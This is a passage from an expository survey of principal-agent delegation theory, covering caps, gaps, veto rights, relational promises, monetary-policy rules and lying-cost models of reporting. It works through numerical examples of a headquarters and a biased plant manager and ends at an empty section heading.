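With equal probabilities, f′ is zero and the ban does harm. The ban helps only where f′/f is below −1/b, which Ball and Gao assume never happens. Their assumption means that the density cannot fall by a factor of more than about 2.7 over any interval of length b. This is a mild requirement when b = 0.1, but when b = 0.3 it could fail if conditions were usually poor and only occasionally good.

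A small bias makes the requirement easier to meet. In their work on relational delegation, Alonso and Matouschek show that a cap is optimal under any smooth distribution when the bias is small. Where headquarters should put the cap still depends on the probabilities of the high states.

A bias that varies strongly with the state is a better reason for a gap. Suppose a timid manager wants 40,000 units in the worst conditions and 60,000 in the best, with his ideal rising evenly in between. He has no bias on average, but he responds to conditions only a fifth as strongly as headquarters would. If he chooses freely, the loss is 0.053. A cap would make the plants for good conditions even smaller. If headquarters permits only 25,000 or 75,000 units, he can't choose a moderate plant and has to act on what he knows. He then chooses the smaller plant when θ is below 0.5 and the larger one when it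 is above, and the loss falls to 0.021.

Melumad and Shibano found that when the bias is sensitive enough to the state, the best menu has only two actions. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives conditions for a more general menu, in which the agent may choose any action below one limit or above a higher one, but none in between.

In the extreme case, the manager wants the largest plant he can get, whatever the value of θ. Letting him choose from an interval is then useless, because he takes its upper end in every state. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, show that the principal should instead let such an agent make a proposal, while keeping the right to fall back on the status quo. His proposals convey information only if the ones he likes better carry a greater risk of rejection. Otherwise he would make the same proposal whatever he knew.

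Gaps are also useful when only a few distinct situations can arise. Anesi and Seidmann illustrate this with juries, which are widely believed to be too eager to reach some verdict. A jury may therefore convict on a lesser charge when the evidence on a serious one is unclear. The judge instructs jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. They therefore cannot compromise on manslaughter if the defendant may have committed murder but certainly did not commit manslaughter.

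In the capacity example, suppose that θ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 and that b = 0.1. Free choice gives a loss of 0.01, as before. If headquarters permits only 0, 50,000 or 100,000 units, a manager who wants 60,000 takes 50,000, and the loss is zero. Cheap talk would also achieve this, since in each state the manager picks the plant headquarters would build anyway. With larger biases or more closely spaced states, the best menu requires a promise from headquarters, and Anesi and Seidmann show that it still leaves out the compromises. As the number of states grows and they fill the scale, the gaps in the menu close and it approaches Holmström's interval.

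Their paper also shows, more surprisingly, that for intermediate biases the principal can do better with an amateur who cannot tell certain states apart than with an expert. This also holds in the continuous model. At b = 0.3, suppose that the manager knows only whether θ is above or below 0.5, and that headquarters permits 30,000 or 80,000 units. If θ is below 0.5, he wants 55,000 on average and is just willing to take the smaller plant. Headquarters' loss is 0.023, less than half the loss with an expert under the best cap. An expert who knew that θ was 0.45 would want 75,000 units and take the larger plant, but the amateur does not know that θ is close to 0.5, so he takes the smaller one.

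### An agent who has to find out first

If the manager has to make an effort to become informed, a tight limit on his choices may discourage him from doing so. But headquarters can also encourage him to learn by ruling out the choice he would make if he were uninformed.

Szalay (2005) showed this for an agent with no bias. Under certain conditions, the principal should forbid the action that both sides would choose if they had no further information. Ball and Gao add a bias. In their model, the agent sees the permitted actions and then decides how much effort to put into an investigation. The investigation reveals either θ exactly or nothing, and more effort makes it more likely to reveal θ.

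With b = 0.1, a manager who has learned nothing expects θ to be 0.5 and wants 60,000 units. Suppose headquarters keeps the cap of 90,000 but also bans everything between 50,000 and 70,000. If his investigation fails, he now has to choose either 50,000 or 70,000. They are equally bad for him, and Ball and Gao assume he takes the one headquarters prefers, 50,000. His gain from learning θ rises from 0.081 to 0.090, so he works harder.

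Headquarters also benefits directly. When the manager is ignorant, its loss falls from 0.093 to 0.083, because he builds the average plant without adding his bias. When he is informed, its loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0093, because the gap sometimes prevents a sensible choice. Even if he works no harder than before, the gap lowers headquarters' expected loss unless his investigation succeeds more than fifteen times in sixteen.

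Ball and Gao prove that for biases up to 1/4, the best menu has both a cap and a gap, whatever the manager's cost of effort. Above 1/4, the ordinary cap of 1 − b is already below the plant he would choose without learning the state, and a plain interval is often enough. Once the bias reaches about 0.36, the best menu never combines the cap with a gap around his favourite. In some cases headquarters should instead add one very large plant that both sides consider too big in every state. The manager chooses it only when he learns that conditions are superb, but having that option makes learning more attractive to him.

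This also changes what kind of manager headquarters should want. If he shares its preferences exactly, headquarters can punish his ignorance only by banning the plant it would also choose without information, which hurts both. If he is slightly biased, headquarters can ban the plant he would choose without information and keep the one it would choose. Ball and Gao find that, for a range of effort costs, the principal prefers a small bias to none. The best bias never exceeds about 0.045 in their main example, so the result doesn't support hiring a manager who disagrees substantially with headquarters. Their proof also depends on investigations either succeeding or failing completely, and they leave open what happens when the agent can choose exactly what to learn.

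### When headquarters does not know the odds

The best cap depends on how likely the high states are, which a firm entering a new market may be unable to estimate reliably. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines which rule gives the smallest loss in the worst state, without assuming any probabilities.

With fixed rules, the best achievable worst-case loss is b² if b is at most 1/2, and full discretion already achieves this. If b is larger, headquarters should fix the plant at 50,000 units, which is never more than 50,000 from the right size and has a worst-case loss of 1/4. Intermediate limits do not reduce the worst-case loss further, because any menu that makes useful use of the manager's information includes a plant that he will choose when it is b too large.

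Under a cap of 1 − b, the error never exceeds b in either direction, so the worst-case loss is b², the same as without the cap. A headquarters that is unsure how likely each state is can therefore impose the cap without increasing its worst-case loss, and it gains on average if the states are roughly equally likely. However, it cannot justify the cap as protection against the worst case.

A random rule gives better protection against the worst case than a fixed one. He and colleagues work through an example with b = 1/2, where the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 1/4. Under the random rule, headquarters builds 25,000 units with probability 1/3, whatever the manager wants. With probability 2/3, it lets him choose anything from 50,000 to 100,000 units.

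If θ is 0, the fixed plant is 25,000 units too large, a loss of 1/16. Given the choice, the manager builds 50,000, a loss of 1/4. The expected loss is (1/3)(1/16) + (2/3)(1/4), or 3/16. If θ is 1/2, the two errors are the same size as when θ is 0, so the expected loss is again 3/16. If θ is 1, the fixed plant is 75,000 units too small, a loss of 9/16, but the manager would choose the right plant of 100,000, so the expected loss is (1/3)(9/16), or 3/16. The expected loss is no higher in any other state. The lottery works because one menu does badly where the other does well, and headquarters is never certain to face the worst loss from either.

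Under the best random rule, headquarters always allows a default plant and never allows capacities just above it. Beyond this gap, it may let the manager choose from a range whose limits it draws at random. At b = 1/2, the default is about 40,800 units, the gap extends to at least 59,200, and the worst-case loss is 0.166. The gap is necessary because the manager wants 50,000 units even in the worst conditions, and he would abandon the default for any capacity closer to that.

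The same rule remains best if headquarters knows only an upper limit on the manager's bias. This extension is useful because a firm with no experience of a market is unlikely to know precisely how much its manager would overbuild there. Other kinds of ignorance lead to other rules, however. He and colleagues cite work in which the principal knows the average state but not the probabilities, and there the best rule is an interval or a lottery over intervals, with no gap.

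Randomising helps much less when interests are close. Under He and colleagues' formula, the best lottery reduces the worst-case loss by a third at b = 1/2 and by about 9 per cent at b = 0.3, but by only about 0.01 per cent at b = 0.1. Randomising can also increase the average loss. If all states are in fact equally likely, the simple lottery at b = 1/2 has an average loss of 0.16, nearly twice the 0.083 that headquarters would lose by always building 50,000 units.

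He and colleagues compare their rule to the stages through which firms approve investments. A project stays at its routine level of funding unless it clears a hurdle, and then much larger sums become available. They also suggest that such rules could help explain why firms' capital spending clusters at very low and fairly high levels. The clustering is consistent with their rule, but economists usually attribute it to the costs of adjusting capital, and it isn't enough on its own to distinguish between the two explanations. Hurdles are common in capital budgeting, but a deliberate lottery over a manager's authority would be harder to run. In the example with b = 1/2, headquarters would have to build the 25,000-unit plant whenever the draw required it, even if the manager had just brought convincing news of perfect conditions.

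## What if the principal cannot commit to a rule?

The best cap for a manager with a bias of 0.1 is 90,000 units, and it works only if headquarters approves every request below it. But each of those requests reveals θ, so headquarters could build the plant it prefers instead and cut its squared error from b², here 0.01, to zero.

A manager who expects headquarters to give in to this temptation will exaggerate, and the two sides will return to ordinary talk. The loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.031, even though the manager has the same information as before.

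### Giving the decision away

Headquarters can remove the temptation by handing over the decision for good, for example by selling the division or giving the manager a contractual right to decide. This prevents it from interfering, but also from imposing a cap. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds that headquarters does better by handing over the decision than by hearing the manager's advice and then deciding, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to headquarters' uncertainty.

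This holds in the uniform case, where handing over the decision gives a loss of b² and talk with N ranges gives a loss of 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. With two or more ranges, N² − 1 is at least 3, so the second term alone is at least b². Headquarters therefore does better to let the manager decide whenever his words would convey any information.

Headquarters learns nothing from the manager's advice when the manager's bias is 1/4 or more, but letting the manager decide is still better than ignoring the manager up to a bias of about 0.289. Headquarters should therefore let the manager decide when the bias is between these two values.

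The figure of 0.289 is the standard deviation of θ, which measures how uncertain headquarters is. Suppose a market survey has shown that θ lies between 0.5 and 0.7. A fixed plant of 60,000 units then has a loss of 0.0033, a third of the loss from letting a manager with a bias of 0.1 decide. Headquarters should now keep the decision if the manager's bias is above about 0.058, rather than 0.289.

Dessein's ranking depends on what the agent knows and how he learns it. *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025) lists later models in which advice can beat delegation because the agent is imperfectly informed or has to choose what to learn. Kartik also reverses the ranking, by making misreporting costly.

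In Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues' *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), advice and delegation do equally well if the parties settle on the right equilibrium. The agent shares the principal's goals and starts with no private information, but may hold different initial beliefs. In the simplest example, a minister must choose between two policies and gains 1 from choosing correctly. A minister who is 80 per cent sure which policy is right will pay at most 0.2 to find out, whereas an undecided minister will pay up to 0.5. A president who wants the question investigated may therefore prefer a minister who is less convinced than she is.

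Foerster and Habermacher add payments for authority, which depend only on who decides and not on the report or the outcome. At b = 0.3, giving the manager the decision raises headquarters' loss from 0.083 to 0.090 and cuts his own from 0.173 to zero. If both sides put the same monetary value on a unit of loss, he can easily compensate headquarters, perhaps by giving up part of his division's budget. Under that assumption, he can compensate headquarters at every bias, so headquarters would never keep the decision just to hear his advice.

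### Keeping a veto

Dessein finds that a veto over a biased manager's proposals typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict between them is extreme. The manager knows which honest proposals the principal would reject, so he disguises them.

Suppose that b = 0.1 and that headquarters can only accept the manager's proposal or fall back on a standard plant of 40,000 units. When θ is 0.4, the manager wants 50,000 units. If he proposed 50,000, headquarters would work out θ and choose the standard plant, which is the size it wants. He therefore proposes 60,000 whenever θ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Headquarters then knows only that θ is 0.5 on average, so it is just willing to accept. For θ between 0.6 and 0.7 he proposes 80,000, and for θ between 0.3 and 0.4 he accepts the standard plant. In all other states he proposes what he wants and headquarters agrees.

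The loss is 0.0113, compared with 0.0100 if headquarters gives up the veto. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, prove that no equilibrium of this game conveys more information, a question that was still open when Dessein made his comparison. Their formulas give a loss of b² + (4/3)b³ in the simple model, so the veto raises the loss from free choice by exactly as much as the best cap lowers it. They also describe an equilibrium that is better for the principal, in which headquarters also rejects anything above 90,000 units. Its loss is b², the same as without the veto.

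The result can change if the states are not equally likely. When θ is between 0.3 and 0.4, the manager accepts 40,000 units instead of overshooting by 10,000, and the average loss in those states falls from 0.010 to 0.0033. Lubensky and Schmidbauer point out that a veto is better if such states are common enough. Marino (2007) reaches a similar conclusion in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* for a veto that deters the agent from proposing low-quality projects he would otherwise carry out.

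Headquarters can do better still if it can choose the fallback. Lubensky and Schmidbauer discuss a result by Mylovanov, which in this example calls for a fallback of 90,000 units. If the manager proposes 70,000, headquarters learns that θ is 0.6 and would like to build 60,000, but its only alternative is 90,000, so it accepts. The manager gets what he wants up to a limit of 90,000 units, as under the best cap, and the loss is again 0.0087. Headquarters no longer has to promise to approve his requests, but it must be unable to amend them, as a legislature is when it considers a committee's bill under a "closed rule". It must also be bound to a fallback that it would usually dislike.

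### Appointing someone in between

Headquarters can also give the decision to a third person whose preferences lie between its own and the manager's. An early version of Dessein's paper, *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2000), explains that such an intermediary limits headquarters' loss of control while still getting enough information from the manager.

At b = 0.3, headquarters learns nothing from the manager's advice. Suppose headquarters appoints a regional director with a bias of 0.15 and lets her decide. Her bias differs from the manager's by only 0.15, so he can credibly tell her whether θ is above or below 0.2. She builds 25,000 units if it is below and 75,000 if it is above, in each case 15,000 more than headquarters would build on the same information. Headquarters' loss is 0.066, compared with 0.083 if it ignores the manager and 0.090 if it lets him decide. The loss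 is also slightly lower than with the best neutral mediator, whose advice headquarters must be willing to follow.

In the uniform model, an intermediary helps only if the manager's bias is above 1/6. Below that, the information lost between the manager and the director always outweighs the gain in control, so headquarters should deal with the manager directly. Headquarters must also be unable to overrule the director, because otherwise the manager would in effect be talking to headquarters again.

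### A reputation for restraint

Most firms delegate through informal promises rather than by selling divisions or giving managers an irrevocable right to decide. These promises can hold if the firm will need managers' trust again. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek model a long-lived principal who faces a new agent in every period, and everyone learns the true state after each decision. If she ever breaks her promise by overruling an agent, later agents stop trusting her and tell her only what they would if she had promised nothing.

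The principal compares a gain today with a loss in every later period. Let δ be the weight she puts on the next decision relative to the current one. Breaking the best cap gains her at most b² now, so she keeps her word if

b² ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (loss from talk − loss under the cap).

With a bias of b = 0.1, headquarters gains 0.01 by breaking its promise, but its loss on each later decision rises by 0.022. Even a rather impatient headquarters will therefore keep the promise, since δ need only be at least 0.31. This minimum falls to about 0.16 with b = 0.05 and rises to 0.75 with b = 0.3. As the bias shrinks, the gain from breaking the promise falls faster than the value of the manager's trust. The cap that is optimal for small biases is therefore also one that the principal can credibly promise, as Alonso and Matouschek show.

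That conclusion depends on what happens after a breach. If headquarters could then sell the division, it would lose 0.010 per decision instead of 0.031, only 0.0013 more than under the cap. It would keep its promise only if δ were at least 0.88. In this case, a smaller bias would make the promise harder to sustain because the cap would hardly improve on free choice, although less would be at stake.

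Alonso and Matouschek summarise the principal's credibility as q, the furthest she can be trusted to depart from the action she considers best. If q is at least b, she can keep the same cap as a principal who can fully commit, and more credibility would not help her. If q is below b, she cannot get the agent to reveal the exact state and can offer only a menu of separate actions.

Suppose that b = 0.1 and that managers trust headquarters to build up to 5,000 units more than it thinks right. If it adds 5,000 units to every plant (q = 0.05), each range in the manager's reports is wider than the one before by 4(b − q) instead of 4b. He can then distinguish three ranges, as if his bias were 0.05, and headquarters builds plants of about 12,000, 35,000 or 78,000 units. Its loss is 0.018, compared with 0.031 from ordinary talk. With this little credibility, headquarters would still do better to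 part with the division, at a loss of 0.010.

Full discretion, by contrast, is never the best informal promise. A principal who can keep a promise never to overrule the agent can also keep a promise to enforce a cap, which tempts her no more to break it and gives her a lower loss. This does not contradict Dessein, who assumes that the principal can commit to handing over the decision but not to a more refined rule.

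In Alonso and Matouschek's example of a menu, a dean may let a university department make one senior offer or two junior offers but forbid three junior offers, even if the junior candidates turn out to be unusually good. Alonso and Matouschek predict that investments will cluster at fewer sizes in firms with severe conflicts of interest or high turnover among top managers. They do not test this prediction, and managers' biases would be hard to measure.

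Sometimes one adviser serves a succession of principals. British civil servants, for instance, remain in post when governments change. Alonso and Matouschek observe that a sufficiently patient adviser would report the exact state to each government, because he would lose more from being disbelieved in future than he could gain by distorting one report. Each government would then get its preferred policy without promising anything.

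### Authority without the right to decide

Agents often control decisions they have no formal right to make. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A board of directors may have the right to reject a project but know so little about the alternatives that it approves whatever management proposes.

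In their model, the agent and the principal each investigate several projects that look alike at the outset, and at least one would be very bad for each of them. If the principal learns the projects' merits, she picks her favourite. Otherwise she approves the agent's proposal, because choosing for herself would be too risky. Her ignorance protects the agent because she cannot infer from his proposal which of the other projects is better. In the capacity example, the agent lacks this protection because headquarters can infer from a request for 70,000 units exactly which plant it would prefer.

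The principal may do better if she does not learn the projects' merits herself. Suppose that her favourite project is worth 1 to her and the agent's favourite is worth 0.8. If she never investigates, the agent expects to get his way and learns the merits with probability 0.9, which gives her 0.72 on average. Suppose instead that, without any effort, she has a one-in-five chance of learning them. If the agent's effort falls in proportion to his chance of getting his way, he learns them with probability 0.72, and her average payoff falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72 × 0.8, or about 0.66. She would need more than a 0.61 chance of learning the merits to do better than if she never investigated.

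This is why Aghion and Tirole see some merit in overloaded managers. A superior who has many subordinates or must decide quickly has little time to look for reasons to overrule them. A firm can also make intervention expensive, for example by letting the agent start a project without approval. The principal then stops the project only if its harm exceeds the cost of reversing it. In the capacity example, a reversal cost greater than b² would protect the manager's choices below the cap.

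Formal authority also affects what the agent will tell the principal. Information that helps her investigate also helps her overrule him, so an agent without this authority keeps it to himself when their interests are far apart. An agent with the formal right to decide can share the information safely, and may gain if she finds a good project he has missed.

### Rules versus discretion in monetary policy

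The phrase "rules versus discretion" is best known from debates about central banks. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, show that choosing the best policy at each moment can give a worse result than following a rule, even when the policymaker shares society's objectives and knows exactly what effects a policy will have. This happens because people act on what they expect the policymaker to do later. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, because a plan that was best when the policymaker made it is no longer the one she wants to carry out.

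Kydland and Prescott illustrate the problem with a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, and nobody would if the government were certain not to provide flood protection. But once the houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. People foresee this and build, so the government pays for protection that a ban on building would have made unnecessary.

Their main example is inflation. Suppose society wants unemployment to be 1.5 percentage points below its natural rate, the level it settles at when inflation matches expectations. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. Society's loss is the squared gap between actual and desired unemployment plus the square of inflation. If expected and actual inflation are both zero, the loss is 2.25.

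However, if people expect zero inflation, the central bank can do better by setting inflation at 0.75 per cent, which lowers unemployment by 0.75 points and halves the loss. People foresee this and build higher inflation into their wages. The bank stops wanting to surprise them only when they expect 1.5 per cent. Unemployment is then back at its natural rate, inflation is 1.5 per cent, and the loss is 4.5, twice the loss under a zero-inflation rule. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it is that this can happen in a society of identical households, with no greedy ruler or conflicting groups.

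Without private information, the argument favours a fixed rule. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) adds information that only the central bank has. Let θ now be the inflation rate that would be best if unemployment were not a concern, and suppose it is uniformly distributed between −4 and 4 per cent. Society's loss is the squared unemployment gap plus the squared distance between inflation and θ. If society could see θ and the bank could commit, the best policy would set inflation at θ/2.

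A bank with full discretion sets inflation at 1.5 + θ/2. It responds correctly to what it knows, but inflation is 1.5 points too high in every state, and the loss is 7.2. A rule of zero inflation removes the excess but does not respond to θ, and its loss is 7.6. An upper limit of 1 per cent has a lower loss than either, at 6.0. The bank chooses freely when θ is negative, and the limit binds when θ is positive.

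Athey and colleagues prove that such an inflation cap is the best arrangement for a broad class of economies. This year's limit does not need to depend on what the bank did last year, although earlier work had suggested that the best contract would be complicated. The proof requires a regularity condition on the probabilities, and they give examples in which the condition fails at a single point and the best limit does depend on the bank's past choices.

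The best cap tightens as the temptation grows. If society wants unemployment 2.5 points below the natural rate instead of 1.5, the best cap in the example falls from 1 per cent to about 0.55 per cent, and it binds almost three-quarters of the time instead of half. At 4 points the cap is zero and binds in every state, so the bank has no discretion left. Similarly, a manager's cap tightens as his bias grows.

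In Holmström's model, however, the conflict comes from the agent's own preferences, which differ from the principal's by b under any rule. The central bank in these models has no preferences of its own, but once people have formed their expectations, it departs from the plan that it or society would have made beforehand. A rule can therefore reduce the conflict as well as contain it. In the example, the cap lowers expected inflation from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent, and how far the bank wants to exceed society's plan falls from 1.5 points to 1. A manager under a cap of 90,000 units still wants to overbuild by 10,000.

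Headquarters is tempted to break its rule only when a request is below the cap, whereas the bank finds an inflation cap hardest to keep once inflation has reached it. Wages are already set by then, and slightly more inflation than the law allows would make society better off that year.

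## How does a shared reference point discipline what the agent reports?

Most of the arrangements described so far that improve on ordinary talk either take the decision away from headquarters or rely on a promise that headquarters would later like to break. Under a reporting standard, headquarters still decides as it likes, but the manager is penalised for misstating the facts. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* works out how this penalty changes what the manager reports.

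### The penalty

Suppose that an honestly completed checklist gives a score equal to θ. This score is the reference point, z. The manager reports r and bears a penalty of c(r − z)², in addition to his loss of (a − θ − b)² from the plant itself. With c = 0.25, overstating conditions by 40,000 units is as unpleasant for him as a plant 20,000 units away from his ideal. Headquarters knows how the checklist works, but not what score the site deserves. (In Bertomeu's model, the reference points themselves are private.)

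Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, gives the example of a sales agent who must back up a demand forecast with numbers and analysis. If he shades the forecast, he has to adjust the supporting numbers to match, and a bigger distortion takes more time. If the penalty grows with the square of the distortion, each further step of exaggeration adds more to it than the last. This assumption is reasonable if, for example, auditors catch misreports with a fixed probability and fines rise more than proportionally with the misstatement.

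The model assumes that someone imposes the penalty. *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver, 2025) instead lets the principal decide, after hearing the agent's message, whether to pay to check it. Agents in good states then tell the truth and those in bad states imitate them, so the principal sometimes checks favourable messages.

### Why nearly everyone exaggerates and nobody is fooled

Suppose first that every manager's report reveals his θ, so that headquarters builds exactly θ. Each manager would still like a slightly larger plant. If he copies the report of a manager whose θ is higher by a small amount ε, the plant grows by ε and his loss from the plant falls by about 2bε. His report must rise by ε times the slope of the reporting rule, r′, which adds about 2c(r − θ)r′ε to his penalty. He stays with his own report only if the two amounts are equal:

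c(r − θ)r′ = b.

An honest report cannot satisfy the condition because it would make the left side zero. The manager exaggerates until the cost of going further equals the gain, which happens only when his report is already too high. Where reports rise one for one with θ, the *inflation*, r − θ, is b/c.

The manager in the worst conditions reports honestly, because there is no manager in worse conditions he could be mistaken for. As conditions improve, inflation rises quickly from zero towards b/c, which is 0.4 when b = 0.1 and c = 0.25. A manager whose site deserves 10,000 units reports 32,000, one whose site deserves 30,000 reports 61,000, and one whose site deserves 50,000 reports 85,000. Headquarters knows the pattern, so it builds the number of units each site deserves.

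The manager at θ = 0.5 would be worse off reporting honestly. If he reported 50,000, headquarters would assume he was exaggerating as usual and would build only about 21,000. He would save a penalty of 0.031, but his loss from the plant would rise from 0.010 to 0.149. The honest report would mislead headquarters here, while the inflated one does not. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates lying from deception for this reason: a lie is a statement that is false in its accepted meaning, and whether it deceives depends on how the audience interprets it.

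### Why the best reports say little

At b = 0.1 and c = 0.25, inflated reports would reach the top of the scale, 100,000 units, at θ = 0.63. Managers in better conditions have no higher report to distinguish themselves. Kartik proves that if a scale has a top, and the manager in the best conditions would honestly report that top, then some managers always make the same report, however large the penalty.

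He concentrates on equilibria in which reports distinguish low states from one another but all high states lead to the same top report, and shows that a refinement for signalling games supports this choice. In the example, the pool of high states starts at θ = 0.62. Headquarters responds to the top report by building a plant for 81,000 units, the average for the pool. The manager at the boundary wants 72,000. This manager can get 62,000 by reporting 99,000, or 81,000 by reporting 100,000. The larger plant is slightly closer to what he wants, but the extra penalty for the higher report exactly offsets that advantage.

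Headquarters makes no error below 0.62, so its entire loss comes from the pool above that point. This loss is 0.38³/12, or 0.0045, compared with 0.031 from ordinary talk.

The table applies Kartik's formulas to other penalties, with b = 0.1 throughout. The last column gives the manager's average penalty.

| Reporting cost c | States headquarters learns exactly | Headquarters' loss | Average penalty |
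|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | none | 0.0308 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | θ below 0.17 | 0.0205 | 0.012 |
| 0.25 | θ below 0.62 | 0.0045 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | θ below 0.76 | 0.0012 | 0.014 |
| 1 | θ below 0.86 | 0.0002 | 0.009 |

As c grows without limit, the pool shrinks to nothing and reports approach the truth. The model then resembles Grossman and Milgrom's, in which lying is impossible. In a version where the manager always wants the largest plant possible, Kartik also lets him leave the form blank without penalty. This option changes nothing if headquarters treats a blank form as a sign of the worst conditions.

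At the other end, when c is 0.0075 or below, every manager reports 100,000 units, so the form carries no information. The manager can still add a remark of "poor" or "good", which divides the scale at 0.3 exactly as in ordinary talk. Kartik therefore cautions in his earlier paper that an organisation is not necessarily communicating badly just because everyone files the same formal report.

### What a longer scale would do

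Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, use a scale with no upper limit, so the agent can always make a higher report. They show that any positive reporting cost then permits an equilibrium in which headquarters learns every state.

Such a standard can be very wasteful. Far from the bottom of an open-ended scale, inflation is close to b/c and the penalty is close to b²/c. With b = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a manager would overstate capacity by a million units, ten times the largest plant under consideration. His penalty would be about 1, a hundred times what headquarters would lose by letting him decide. As c approaches zero, both the inflation and the penalty grow without limit, although at exactly zero the reports become cheap talk again. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) finds the same jump in a different model and notes that an agent in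 this position would probably refuse to communicate if he could.

Whether a scale has a top depends on what it measures. Kartik and colleagues mention an analyst's forecast of a share price, which has no natural upper limit, and a military expert's advice on dividing a fixed budget, which does. The pool at the top matters less when the range of states is long, because it is a smaller share of that range. Grades and checklist scores usually stop at the best case, and the pool there can be substantial.

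A form could instead leave room for exaggeration. Kartik notes that full separation may be possible if the highest report the form allows exceeds what the best manager would honestly say. At b = 0.1 and c = 0.25, a form that accepted figures up to 139,000 units would allow full separation, even though no plant above 100,000 is being considered. Headquarters' loss would fall to zero, and the average penalty would rise from 0.019 to 0.028. But the result requires an auditor to treat an impossible figure as a slightly larger version of an ordinary overstatement, which is hard to imagine.

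Kartik and colleagues also show that credulous readers can substitute for a penalty. Suppose there is no penalty, but headquarters takes the report at face value with probability 1/4. If the manager exaggerates too much, he risks getting a larger plant than even he wants. If the scale has no upper or lower limit and b = 0.1, he overstates by b divided by 1/4, again 40,000 units. A headquarters that allows for this builds the right plant, while a credulous one builds a plant 40,000 units too large. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason to require banks to separate their research from their investment banking, because sophisticated investors can correct for an inflated recommendation but naive ones need protection.

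### Reporting to headquarters or deciding for it

Dessein found that headquarters should hand the decision to the agent whenever ordinary talk would convey any information. Kartik shows that with a high enough reporting cost, headquarters does better to keep the decision, whatever the agent's bias. In the uniform model, a cost of 1/4 is enough.

When c is at least 1/4, the pool is at most 4b long, so headquarters loses at most (4b)³/12, or 16b³/3. This is less than b², the loss from letting the manager decide, whenever b is below 3/16. As interests get closer, the pool shrinks, and the loss from pooling falls faster than the loss from the manager's overshooting. For biases between 3/16 and 0.289, Kartik proves that headquarters still loses less than by letting the manager decide if the cost is large enough, and finds numerically that a cost of 1/4 is enough. Above 0.289, even ignoring the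 manager is better than letting him decide.

At b = 0.1, the standard gives headquarters a smaller loss than free choice once c reaches about 0.13. With c = 0.25, it also beats the best cap, with a loss of 0.0045 against 0.0087. At b = 0.3, the loss is 0.043 with the standard and 0.054 with the cap. A strong standard can help even when b is above 1/2, where none of the other arrangements does. With b = 0.6 and c = 1, it reduces headquarters' loss from 0.083 to 0.027.

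Kartik's comparison covers only the principal's welfare, and the manager's interests differ. At b = 0.1 and c = 0.25, the manager loses 0.033 on average under the standard, more than half of it in penalties. If he made the decision himself, he would lose nothing and headquarters would lose only 0.010. Moving from that arrangement to the standard therefore gains headquarters about 0.006 and leaves the manager 0.033 worse off. But if the standard replaces informal advice, both gain, with the manager's loss falling from 0.041 to 0.033. The case for a standard is therefore much stronger in a firm that would decide centrally anyway.

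### Clusters at a threshold

Company earnings reports bunch differently. Managers report as if they had targets to meet, such as avoiding a loss or a fall in earnings, and this leaves gaps and jumps in the distribution of reported figures. This is puzzling because managers' pay does not seem to jump at these targets, as Kandel, Kadan and Guttman note in *A Rational Expectations Theory of the Kink in Earnings Reports*.

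Guttman, Kadan and Kandel (2006), in *A rational expectations theory of kinks in financial reporting*, study a manager whose pay depends on the share price and for whom misreporting is costly. Their model has the usual equilibrium, in which every manager inflates earnings and investors infer the true figure. It also has equilibria in which managers with very good or very bad earnings reveal them, while those in between all make the same report.

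For example, suppose that the penalty is the square of the overstatement in cents per share, that the manager values each cent on the share price at 6, and that investors price the share at expected earnings. If investors can work out true earnings from every report, every manager overstates by 3 cents. Now suppose that investors expect every manager with true earnings between −4 and −2 cents to report exactly zero. If −2 is three times as likely as −4, and the likelihood rises evenly between them, investors who see a zero infer average earnings of −2.83 cents.

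A manager with earnings of −4 can report −1 and be valued at −4, or report zero and be valued at −2.83. The higher valuation is worth 7 to him, but his penalty also rises by 7, from 9 to 16. A manager with earnings of −2 can report +1 and be valued at −2. If he reports zero instead, he loses 5 from the lower valuation and saves 5 in penalty. Both managers are therefore indifferent between their two options. Managers with earnings between −4 and −2 strictly prefer to report zero, and those outside that range prefer not to. As a result, apart from the companies that report exactly zero, none reports a profit or loss smaller than 1 cent, although true earnings have no gaps.

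The expectation sustains itself, and nothing in pay or penalties makes zero special. Managers who pool also gain, since their average penalty is 8.3 instead of 9. In an earlier version, *Adding the Noise* (2003), Guttman, Kadan and Kandel therefore describe pooling as a way to reduce earnings management, even though it looks manipulative. They find that pooling arises when pay depends on the share price, but not when pay depends directly on reported earnings, because the manager then has no reason to care what investors infer. Their later paper, *Dividend Stickiness and Strategic Pooling* (2010), applies the same logic to companies that pay the same dividend over a range of earnings.

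Clusters alone do not establish this explanation, because *Discontinuity in Earnings Distributions* offers another, in which a high report makes investors think earnings are better but also less precisely measured. For firms whose earnings are strongly persistent, this produces a cluster just above the figure investors expected and a hole just below it. *Do Bright-Line Earnings Surprises Really Affect Stock Price Reactions?* finds no special price reaction at such thresholds after controlling for the bias that investors expect. That result fits the example, where investors value a report of zero at −2.83, close to the −3 they would get by deducting the usual 3 cents. The result also suggests that a manager who just meets a target is not necessarily fooling the market.

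### What a label cannot do

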